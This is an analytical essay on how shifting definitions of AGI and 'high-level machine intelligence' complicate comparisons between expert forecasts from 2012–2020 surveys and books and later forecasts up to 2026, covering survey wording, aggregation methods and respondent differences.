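# How Changing Definitions of AGI Affect Comparisons Between 2014–2020 Forecasts and Later Ones

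## What an AGI forecast consists of, and how its definition can change

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are estimates of when AI will have broad ability rather than skill at only one kind of task. Writers differ on how much ability is enough. People made such forecasts before the term AGI existed. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would be before computers showed "intelligence at adult human level", and people have collected such estimates ever since.

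Two of these dates, from polls thirteen years apart, are nearly the same, but the polls defined the technology differently. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll of 170 experts from 2012 and 2013, who typically gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by around 2040 to 2050. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported a median of 2050 for "AGI" from the institute's standing panel of AI experts, polled in spring 2026. The earlier definition required a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The 2026 definition requires one that outperforms 90% of professionals, but only at non-physical work. Because of this difference, the similar dates don't show that ChatGPT and later advances left experts' expectations unchanged.

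Most of the older dates come from a few books, interviews and surveys. The 2012–13 poll was partly groundwork for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a larger survey of machine-learning researchers, conducted in 2016, and Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) collects interviews with leading figures in the field. The later forecasts were made after the arrival of large language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text and are the systems behind chatbots. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Other later forecasts come from the 2026 panel, and many come from small research groups and company leaders.

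These works use different terms. "Human-level AI", the loosest of the older ones, means AI that matches people in general ability, often without specifying which people or which abilities. Müller and Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) because they found the older phrase elusive and likely to put respondents off. Other researchers kept the name but changed the definition, so the meaning of HLMI depends on the survey. "Full automation of labour" (FAOL) is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. "Superintelligence", in Bostrom's 2014 sense, is an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Transformative AI" is defined by the size of its effect on the world rather than by comparison with people, usually with the industrial revolution as the yardstick.

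### Years, odds and medians

A forecast needs a probability as well as a year, because a year alone could mean "probably by then" or "possibly by then". Müller and Bostrom therefore asked each respondent for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Someone who gave those answers saw a one-in-ten chance that HLMI would arrive by 2022 and a one-in-ten chance that it would still not have arrived by 2075. The 50% year is what people usually mean by a "timeline".

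"Median" can mean either one person's 50% year or the middle answer when a group's answers are put in order. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the group's median 50% year was 2040 but the mean was 2081, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers raised the mean. The averages exclude seven people who ticked "never" at the 50% mark.

Grace and colleagues instead fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average crossed 50%, which was 2047. The choice of method can change the result. Suppose two forecasters give a 50% chance by 2040 and a third gives almost no chance before 2100. The median of their three 50% years is 2040, but the average of their probabilities for 2040 is 33%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% later.

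Forecasts also come with conditions. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The 2026 panel first estimated the probability of AGI before 2100, then the year it would arrive if it did come by then. The median answers were 80% and 2050. A person with both views would give AGI by 2050 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Their overall probability would reach 50% when the conditional probability reached 62.5%, which would happen between 2050 and 2065, since the panel's conditional probability for 2065 was 75%. The panel's 2050 is therefore not quite the same kind of 50% year that Müller and Bostrom collected, regardless of how each survey defined AGI.

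### Where a definition can be stricter or looser

Definitions of advanced AI vary along at least eight dimensions.

| Dimension | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | Most | All |
| Physical work | Excluded | Included |
| Human comparison | A typical person | The best in the field |
| Cost | No limit | Cheaper than a human worker |
| Human help | Allowed | None: the machine works unaided |
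| Stage | Feasible | Deployed |
| Number of systems | A different one for each job | One for everything |
| Proof | A test score | An effect on the world (usually stricter, not always) |

The word "most" is ambiguous. Müller and Bostrom wrote "most human professions" and later thought they should perhaps have specified whether they meant most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people have. A machine could master translation, bookkeeping and hundreds of other small occupations and still be no use in the shops, lorries and hospital wards where much of the workforce is employed. Grace and colleagues required "every task", so a single task that machines can't yet do is enough to delay the date.

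Physical work will probably be among the last things AI can do. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected most of 39 listed tasks to be feasible for AI within ten years, but they expected it to take 17 years before AI could wire a new house. An AI that could never do so might still count as AGI under the 2026 panel's definition, which covers only mainly non-physical occupations.

The human comparison specifies a group of people and a rank within it. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of levels in 2023, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the upper levels as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, the 90th, the 99th, and better than everyone. The word "skilled" matters because a program that drafts contracts better than a random passer-by may be worse than every practising lawyer. One of Müller and Bostrom's experts wrote back that they could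 not tell what a "typical human" was.

A system that did a lawyer's job as well as the best lawyers, but at twice a lawyer's wage, would be too expensive under some definitions of AGI and not others. Müller and Bostrom set no limit on cost, and the 2026 panel allows up to five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The system would fail the definition of Grace and colleagues, which requires machines to do the work "better and more cheaply". Their definition also specifies "unaided machines", which excludes a program whose X-ray reports a doctor has to correct before anyone can use them. OpenAI's 2018 charter similarly requires systems to be "highly autonomous", according to *AGI*, an overview of definitions by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems.

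Grace and colleagues used a loose standard of feasibility for the individual tasks in their survey. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in under a year, should it choose to, so a capability could count before anyone had built it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that the DeepMind ladder does not require deployment either, because law, ethics or safety might keep a capable system off the market. The 2026 panel, by contrast, required a system that customers can buy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates the existence of a capability, its deployment, and the start of measurable change in society. It points out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Similarly, the sector-wide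 productivity gain from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it.

Definitions differ in whether they require one system or accept many, a difference that is easy to miss. Müller and Bostrom's HLMI is a single machine that can carry out most professions. Grace and colleagues' full automation of labour requires only that, for every occupation, "machines could be built" to do it, so a separate machine for each job would be enough. The science journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), makes the related point that breadth and level of ability are independent. His examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

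Definitions of AGI also differ in what counts as evidence that it has arrived. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a "well-educated adult" as the standard and tests for it with a battery scored from 0% to 100%, where 100% is AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. METR lists economic definitions that require $100 billion in profits or world growth of 10%. Such effects would normally come after the capability, though a company might conceivably earn $100 billion from a product that nobody would call general. Forecasting websites have to state in advance the conditions that will settle a question, which are called its "resolution criteria". The 2026 panel's question is settled by a vote, and AGI counts as existing once more than half of the panellists agree that the definition has been met.

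### Three reasons for a changed date

A later forecast may give a different year from an earlier one because the forecasters changed their minds about AI, because the definition of AGI changed, or because different people answered. More than one of these can happen at once, and their effects on the forecast year can cancel out.

The clearest evidence that beliefs have changed comes from fixed-wording comparisons, in which people answer the same question at different times. Grace and colleagues used the same definition of HLMI in 2022 and 2023, and the year by which respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. They surveyed researchers from six publication venues in 2023, up from two, but found that those from the original two held opinions very close to those of the full sample. Changed belief is therefore by far the best explanation for the earlier date.

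A change of definition is harder to spot because it often goes unannounced. In "definitional drift", a term such as AGI gradually comes to require more, or less, than it did. Musser thinks that AI reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions and still lacks essential faculties by others. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition. "Moving the goalposts" is a harsher charge, that someone changed the criterion after the fact so that a result would no longer count, or would count too easily, whereas drift can happen without that motive. Both differ from a "framing effect", where the question asks for the same thing and only the wording has changed.

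If every system that meets definition A also meets definition B, then A cannot arrive before B, and a consistent forecaster must give A the same date or a later one. Many pairs of definitions can't be ordered this way because each is stricter than the other in some respects. The 2026 panel's AGI is stricter than the HLMI of 2012–13 on the human comparison and on cost, but looser on physical work. Forecasters who think robotics will take longest would date the 2026 version earlier, while those who think going from the level of a typical worker to the top tenth will take longest would date it later. The near match between 2040–2050 and 2050 could therefore mean that experts have come to expect much faster progress or that their expectations have hardly changed.

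The rule is more useful for a forecast from November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and able to automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Their human comparison is stricter than the panel's, yet their date is some two decades earlier. The panel also required the system to be on sale at a limited price, which might add a few years but seems unlikely to add twenty. Most of the gap must therefore come from what the 2026 forecasters believed, including what they had learned since the spring. Sarma and colleagues find more generally that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often disagree sharply about timelines even when the definition is fixed.

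Forecasts can also depend heavily on who answers. Of Müller and Bostrom's 170 responses, 72 came from people at two conferences on AGI, and that group's median was 2040. The 29 from the hundred most-cited AI authors had a median of 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) used the 2012–13 definition to survey a much larger sample of AI and robotics experts, partly on the guess that people outside the AGI community would be more cautious. In the 2023 survey, researchers whose undergraduate education was in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Groups also differ in accuracy. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI progress more than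 AI experts had, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The remedy is to survey the same people over time, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in 2026 when it compared 264 people's answers to a question about AI's impact with their own answers from the previous summer.

Forecasts often differ for all three reasons at once. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for "HLMI" from an earlier round of forecasters, while Grace and colleagues report 2047. Both use the same term, but in the 2030 forecast it means AI better than humans at every cognitive task, with no requirement about physical work or cost. The respondents were 421 people, recruited mainly through posts on X and a newsletter, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as fairly junior. They also answered later than the researchers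 surveyed in 2023, with newer models to look at. The two dates alone don't show how much of the 17-year gap is due to each cause.

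## "High-level machine intelligence": one name, several definitions

Between 2012 and 2025, researchers surveyed people using at least five definitions of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The resulting estimates of the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving range from 2026 to 2076. Part of that spread comes from the definitions, and part from who answered and how the researchers turned the answers into a single year.

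### The original definition, 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They based the definition on what the machine can do because it is unclear what intelligence is or whether anyone can measure it on a single scale. They also wanted a name with no history, because they worried that "artificial general intelligence" or "singularity" would tie the questionnaire to one camp. At the time, "artificial general intelligence" was the label of a small minority of researchers who wanted to build general AI directly.

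They sent the questionnaire to four groups:

| Group | Replies | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences, Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
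| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

A large share of the answers came from the AGI conferences, which helps explain why the overall 50% year is 2040 when the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050.

People who distrusted the idea may have been less likely to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 non-respondents by personal email and got three more answers. On average, those three people gave earlier 50% dates than their groups had, but three answers are too few to show whether sceptics stayed away.

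Some of those who did answer had trouble with the wording. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page on the poll's website, collects their remarks. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer wasn't sure what "most human professions" meant, and expected the range of professions to have changed completely by the time such a machine existed. An anonymous respondent asked whether a system built for a single profession would qualify. If so, the respondent thought machines might already have reached the target, depending on how finely one divides human work, since "scientist" can be one profession or hundreds. J. Mark Bishop took the definition to mean command of most professions at once, couldn't seriously imagine a computer managing that, and concluded that the answer had to be "never". Respondents' interpretations of the same definition therefore ranged from something that may have existed in 2012 to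 something that never would.

The definition also doesn't specify whether HLMI needs a body, and respondents disagreed about this. Caspar Bowden asked whether it presupposed androids, since software could plausibly work as an ordinary accountant, doctor or lawyer but not as a tennis player. Argyris Dentsoras, who applies AI to engineering design, supposed that HLMI should cover physical activities as well as mental ones.

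The definition also doesn't specify how general the machine has to be. Müller and Bostrom thought HLMI would very likely be able to pass a classic Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in written conversation. But one respondent pictured a bundle of narrow programs that met the definition by diagnosing illnesses, doing legal work and so on, without being generally intelligent.

Bostrom's 2014 book presents the same poll answers as forecasts of "human-level machine intelligence", according to *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research project that collects AI forecasts. The new term was meant to avoid that idea. Müller and Bostrom posted the paper to a preprint server in August 2025, so a reader who goes by the posting date could mistake opinions from 2012 and 2013 for new ones.

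### The stricter definition of 2016

Katja Grace and colleagues made this definition stricter. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". The team told respondents to ignore aspects of a task where being human is an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. Of the 1,634 authors the team contacted from two leading machine-learning conferences, 352 replied. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

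According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), one reason for the change was that the organisers feared people had taken the older definition to mean a fairly low level of performance. Grace and colleagues called their version "more demanding" and inferred that surveys with looser definitions should, other things being equal, predict earlier dates.

The 2012–13 median of 2040 fits that prediction, but the two surveys also sampled different people. More than two-fifths of the earlier respondents came from AGI conferences, while everyone in 2016 had published at a machine-learning conference. Within the 2016 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave the same chance within 74. A somewhat different mix of respondents could therefore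 have moved the combined date by several years under the same definition.

The 2016 definition is also looser than its predecessor in two ways. It accepts a different machine for each task, and its instruction about juries excludes some work. This probably matters little in practice, since anyone who could build all those machines could presumably connect them. The change from "most professions" to "every task" matters much more.

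### Two surveys that both gave 2061

A few months later, in January and February 2017, the computer scientist Toby Walsh used the Müller–Bostrom definition to survey a new set of people. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* reports the answers of 200 authors from two general AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program.

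| Group | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of the article | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The AI experts' 50% year is the same as in the 2016 survey, although a machine could satisfy Walsh's definition while falling well short of "every task". These two surveys can't show that researchers have a date in mind for "very advanced AI" and give it regardless of the definition, though they may well do so.

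To begin with, the exact match is an accident of arithmetic. Walsh's form offered six years, from 2025 to 2100, plus "after 2100" and "never". Nobody could answer 2061. Fewer than half of the AI experts chose 2050 or earlier, more than half chose 2075 or earlier, and Walsh interpolated between the two. An expert who privately thought 2060 had to pick one of those neighbours, so the true middle opinion could easily lie ten years to either side. (The 90% years are shakier still, because they lie beyond the last year on the form.)

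The 2016 survey's date of 2061 was calculated differently, by averaging fitted probability curves from two versions of the question. Half of the respondents named the years by which HLMI would reach a given probability, as in the 2012–13 poll and Walsh's, and the other half gave probabilities for given years. Among those who named years, AI Impacts reports a plain median of 40 years, or about 2057. That figure is better for comparison with Walsh's, but it makes the puzzle slightly worse because the stricter definition now has the earlier date.

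A consistent forecaster would almost never give this ordering, because a set of machines that does every task better than human workers can also do most professions as well as a typical person. Unless the respondents paid little attention to the wording, something other than the definitions must have made the dates closer.

The most likely explanation is the difference in respondents. Walsh's AI experts came from general AI conferences and the 2016 respondents from machine learning, the branch of AI behind most of the advances of those years, so the 2016 group may have been more optimistic. Such differences can be large even when the definition is the same. In Walsh's survey, readers of the article put HLMI 22 years earlier than the AI experts did. The AI experts' date was in turn 11 years later than that of the most-cited authors surveyed in 2012–13, who were given the same definition, although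 Walsh had thought that recent successes in deep learning might bring the date forward.

The order of the questions may have contributed. Walsh's respondents reached HLMI only after judging whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that in the 2016 survey, those asked about HLMI got that question first. Considering jobs such as economist, civil engineer and technical writer beforehand might well make a person more cautious about "most human professions". According to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, respondents who saw fewer occupations at risk also tended to expect HLMI later. That correlation doesn't show that judging the occupations changed anyone's date. But 2016 respondents who were asked about full automation of labour, after considering a list of specific jobs, gave much later dates for it than others gave for HLMI.

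The two surveys would give the same date if the stricter definition had no effect and the two groups thought alike. They would also give the same date if the stricter definition added 15 years to anybody's forecast and Walsh's experts were, for unrelated reasons, 15 years more cautious than the machine-learning authors. The results fit both explanations and many in between, but they count against the simpler explanation that a stricter definition adds decades and nothing else about the surveys matters. To tell the explanations apart, someone would have to randomly assign one of the two definitions to each researcher on a single list.

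### "Almost all tasks": the American public in 2018 and researchers in 2019

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) surveyed 2,000 Americans using a definition that falls between "most" and "every" task. They defined high-level machine intelligence as machines being able to do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". They gave the example of asking the subtle common-sense questions that a travel agent would ask, and told respondents to leave out tasks that law or custom reserves for people.

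The median respondent gave this a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe also combined the answers using the 2016 survey's method, which gave a 50% chance by 2026. The earliest year on the form was 2028, so the 2026 date depends on extending the fitted curves back beyond the data. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering were slightly more cautious, with a median of 50% by 2028.

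The gap between the public's 2026 and the researchers' 2061 is 35 years. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that the definitions explain it, and gave two reasons. The first is that the gap is too big. Walsh's survey supports this, since it found a 22-year gap between experts and readers who were given the same definition. The second reason is weaker. They wrote that an earlier pilot study had produced similar results with the 2016 definition, but the wording they quote from that pilot describes computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", which can complete tasks as successfully as the average person. That is much less demanding than "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The pilot shows that Americans also gave early dates for another undemanding definition, but not what dates they would have given for the strict one.

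"The median human" is also a much lower standard than it looks. The median human can't remove an appendix, audit a company or fly a plane, so a machine that did these things badly would still outperform the median human. Respondents may not have read the phrase that literally, but the next survey's definition ruled out this reading.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed machine-learning researchers in late 2019, with a few answers from March 2020. They compared machines with "the median human paid to do that task", which means a surgeon for surgery and an auditor for audits. They defined "almost all" tasks as more than 90% of those in O\*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves. Of all the HLMI definitions, this one comes closest to being checkable. It still counts tasks rather than hours or wages, so a rare task can carry as much weight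 as one that takes up millions of working days. Zhang and colleagues called this version "human-level machine intelligence" and kept "high-level" for the 2016 definition, so the H in HLMI changed meaning again.

The 289 researchers who answered this question gave a 50% chance by 2060. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 result by their own method, got 2058, and described expert opinion as stable. But the newer definition was looser, since it required 90% of tasks instead of all of them and had no condition about cost. If looser definitions lead to earlier forecasts, forecasts under a constant definition would have moved later.

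There is some evidence for such a shift. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed the 2016 respondents again, using the strict 2016 wording, and could match 49 people's answers across the two years. This group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. New respondents to the same survey, who were given the loose definition, gave 2060. The 16-year difference is in the direction Grace and colleagues had predicted, and the returning group's 2016 date had been only slightly later than the full sample's. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to a direct test of the definition, but it isn't very close, because the group was small and nobody assigned the definitions at random. The move from 2062 to 2076 also wasn't statistically significant, so chance could account for a good part of the gap.

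### Cognitive tasks only: the survey for 2025

The AI Futures Project's median of 2030 uses another definition. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) describe a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and mostly concerned AI test scores, company revenues and risks over the coming year. An optional background question on HLMI asked for the year with a 50% probability of a system that can do "every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition drops "unaided" from the 2016 version and makes an important addition, the word "cognitive".

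Later descriptions of the survey changed the definition in different directions. The AI Futures Project summarised it as AI "better than humans at every cognitive task" and spelled out HLMI as "human-level", leaving out the condition about cost that respondents saw. Epoch AI, in an article produced jointly with the survey's organisers, instead quoted the 2016 definition and added that it seemingly included robotics. On that reading, half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human plumbers and nurses by 2030, but the question they answered did not require machines to do so.

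The difference affects comparisons with older surveys because any set of machines that meets the 2016 definition also meets the 2025 one. A consistent forecaster therefore can't give the 2025 version a later date, and one who expects robotics to lag will give it a much earlier date. The word "cognitive" alone may account for some of the 31-year gap between 2061 and 2030. The forecasting website Metaculus still asks the question with its wording unchanged, in *year of machine intelligence outperforming humans*, where the estimate is April 2028.

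The strict definition has also been altered in retelling. Grace kept it for later surveys, and AI Impacts gives the 2023 wording as "better and more cheaply". 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers advice organisation, has "better or more cheaply". With "or", a machine that did every job badly but very cheaply would meet the definition.

### The definitions side by side

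| Dimension | Experts 2012–13; Walsh 2017 | Researchers 2016 | US public 2018 | Researchers 2019 | Survey for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work | Most professions | Every task | Almost all economically relevant tasks | Over 90% of the tasks in O\*NET | Every cognitive task |
| Physical work | Not stated | Included | Included by implication | Included | Excluded |
| Human comparison | A typical human | Human workers | The median human | The median person paid to do the task | Human workers |
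| Cost | No limit | Cheaper than workers | No limit | No limit | Cheaper than workers |
| Human help | Not stated | None | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Number of systems | One | Many allowed | Many allowed | Many allowed | Apparently one |
| 50% year | 2040; 2061 (AI experts) | 2061 | 2026 | 2060 | 2030 |

The 2016 definition compares machines with "human workers" but doesn't specify whether a machine has to beat the best electrician in the world or an ordinary one. Zhang and Dafoe took it to mean better than all humans. Under the 2019 definition, beating an ordinary electrician is enough.

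A hypothetical system does all desk work, including writing contracts, auditing accounts, designing bridges and answering customers. It does this work better than nearly all professionals in those fields and for a tenth of the price, but it can't lift a box, drive a van or wire a house.

The system counts as HLMI under the 2025 definition but not under the 2016 one, because failing a single manual task disqualifies it, however good its legal drafting becomes. It almost certainly fails the 2019 definition too, since O\*NET covers cooks, carpenters and care workers, whose manual tasks surely make up more than a tenth of the list. It also seems to fail the definition that Zhang and Dafoe gave the public, because "almost all" economically relevant tasks would presumably include building and cleaning, though a respondent thinking of the travel agent might well have said it qualified.

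The original definition doesn't make clear whether a system without hands would qualify. Such a system could be an accountant but not a roofer, and it could do only part of many other jobs on the list. It could keep a nurse's records perfectly, for example, but couldn't turn a patient over in bed. Bowden, who thought software alone could be a doctor, would probably have said the system qualified, and Dentsoras would have said it didn't. Their forecasts may both be included in the same median of 2040.

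Small changes to the machine change which definitions it meets. If it costs twice as much as the people it replaces, it no longer counts as HLMI under the 2025 definition, and it remains as doubtful as before whether it meets the original one. If its makers give it robot bodies that handle 95% of manual tasks as well as a good tradesperson, it meets the 2019 definition but still fails the 2016 one. A person who expected the desk-bound version in 2030 and robots able to do all the rest in 2055 could answer "2030" to one question about HLMI and "2055" to another without being inconsistent.

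## "Human-level AI" and "AGI" in the books and interviews of 2014–2020

Most people outside the field read forecasts of advanced AI in books rather than survey papers, and the books rarely kept the surveys' wording. Some paired a forecast year from a survey with the author's own description of the technology. Martin Ford collected new forecasts for *Architects of Intelligence*, but his question included no definition. By then, the meaning of "AGI" had also changed from its original use as the name of a kind of research.

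### Where "AGI" came from

*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) contains the earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence". It argued that self-replicating factories and thinking machines could start an arms race that nuclear deterrence would not contain. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used "advanced artificial general intelligence" for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". These systems would reason with general knowledge and could replace people in essentially any industrial or military operation that needs intelligence, such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. They would not have to be conscious or built like a brain.

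This definition sets a level of ability, though the word "advanced" leaves open whether a weaker machine could also be an AGI. Gubrud thought the technology might arrive within the first few decades of the 21st century, and he did not expect it to stop at the human level. Even a machine that only reproduced human intelligence would probably outperform people, because it would never tire and its makers could copy it without giving each copy a 20-year education.

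AI researchers didn't notice the paper, and others later coined the term again. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel credits "artificial general intelligence" to Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind. Another researcher, Peter Voss, told an Intel interviewer that he, Goertzel and Legg had settled on it together. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Goertzel recalled that the term "lacked a certain pizazz". But the inventor Ray Kurzweil's term, "strong AI", implied that existing programs were weak, which seemed a poor description of a champion chess program like Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a claim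 about whether computers can have minds.

At first, AGI was a label for research. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, wrote that this body of work had never had a name and that "in this book we christen it". The book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, contrasts AGI with "narrow AI", meaning programs that play chess, diagnose illnesses or prove theorems. An AGI project aimed to build software that could solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains and control itself. The chapter doesn't specify how many domains, or how well the software would have to perform in them.

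Humans were the model for generality, since the software was supposed to handle problems from any domain "in the same sense that a human can". But Pennachin and Goertzel didn't think people were especially general. Much of human ability is specialised for seeing, moving and dealing with other people, and nobody can imitate a pocket calculator without long delays. They also considered passing the Turing test sufficient but not necessary for AGI. A program without a body probably couldn't talk convincingly about having the flu, but that wouldn't be evidence against its intelligence.

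The idea of AGI was demanding even though it set no fixed level. Goertzel's early description required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was created. *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the history of the term, calls this an ambitious threshold because it concerns how a system thinks as well as what it does. Most survey definitions of HLMI have no such condition, so a machine with no understanding of itself could meet them by doing the work.

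Researchers were still undecided about the target ten years later. In their *Introduction* to a 2012 collection on AGI theory, Wang and Goertzel treated the precise definition of AGI as part of what researchers were trying to find out. One contribution recommended working up through nonhuman kinds of intelligence and discussed octopuses. Another set out a mathematical ideal of rational behaviour that no person comes close to. In 2026 Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

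In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term "AGI" as an attempt to return to the field's original goal. But Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, calls it "a pejorative" aimed at everyone whose research was less ambitious.

Forecasters couldn't put a date on a field of research, or on generality, which comes in degrees, so they had to define AGI as a milestone, and matching a person was the obvious choice. The change was under way by 2011, when Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called AGI the emerging term for "real" AI, according to *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a list of definitions since 1947. They still described generality as what existing programs lacked. By 2018, Ford was treating "AGI" and "human-level AI" as synonyms.

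### Seven books and their dates

Ford (2018) interviewed 23 prominent people in AI for *Architects of Intelligence*. The other main books of the period each had a single author: the roboticist and AI researcher Murray Shanahan, the physicist Max Tegmark, the computer scientists Toby Walsh and Stuart Russell, the philosopher Toby Ord, and Bostrom.

| Book | What the machine has to do | Date | Whose estimate |
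|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 | The 2012–13 expert poll |
| Shanahan, *The Technological Singularity* (2015) | Match a person's general intelligence, including common sense and creativity | None | None |
| Tegmark, *Life 3.0* (2017) | Any cognitive task, at least as well as people | Around mid-century | AI researchers at a 2015 conference |
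| Ford, *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) | Be "a true thinking machine" | 2099, a mean | 18 of the interviewees |
| Walsh, *2062* (2018) | Be as intelligent as people | 2062 | Walsh's 2017 survey of experts |
| Russell, *Human Compatible* (2019) | Learn and perform any kind of task without special engineering for it | Within about 80 years | Russell |
| Ord, *The Precipice* (2020) | Exceed people in almost every domain | 2061 | The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers |

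Only Russell gave a date of his own, and he did so reluctantly. Citations such as "Bostrom (2014) predicted 2040" or "Ord (2020) expects AGI by 2061" therefore attribute other people's forecasts to the cited authors.

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) complained that reviewers had credited him with a strong opinion about timing when he had none. He cites a survey of leading researchers for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050 and says only that the figure "doesn't seem entirely crazy". In the 2012–13 poll, 2050 was the median for the 100 most-cited authors, not the overall median.

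*Superintelligence reading group 2*, an online discussion guide from 2014, quotes Bostrom's view in the book that the poll's medians put too little probability on late dates. Bostrom thought a 10% chance of still not having HLMI in 2075 was too low, and would have been too low even for 2100. This view is compatible with accepting 2040 as the 50% year, because it concerns only the later part of the forecast. Bostrom also warned that such polls "do not let us draw any strong conclusion".

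Bostrom printed the poll's definition next to its forecast dates. A Bloomberg report that ran in the NZ Herald also quoted the definition, but then said Bostrom was interested in an intelligence with intuition and logic, neither of which is in the definition. The report ended by saying that the field's brightest minds were predicting "the end of human intellectual supremacy by midcentury". But the definition only required a machine to do most jobs as well as a typical person, which would leave it well behind the best mathematicians and surgeons.

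Shanahan avoided the problem by exploring scenarios instead of predicting dates. A forecast would still have been hard to settle, because the book emphasizes common sense and creativity. People could argue for years over whether a program has common sense, whereas an employer can check whether it does the accounts properly.

Tegmark's definition of AGI is stricter than the one in Bostrom's poll because it requires "any" task instead of most professions, but looser because it covers only cognitive tasks. A system that can only do desk work could therefore be an AGI in *Life 3.0*. The book's mid-century date is the median from a poll at a conference in Puerto Rico, where some researchers gave dates centuries away. Tegmark concluded from this disagreement that nobody knew when AGI would arrive, so he gives the median less weight than people do when they quote it alone.

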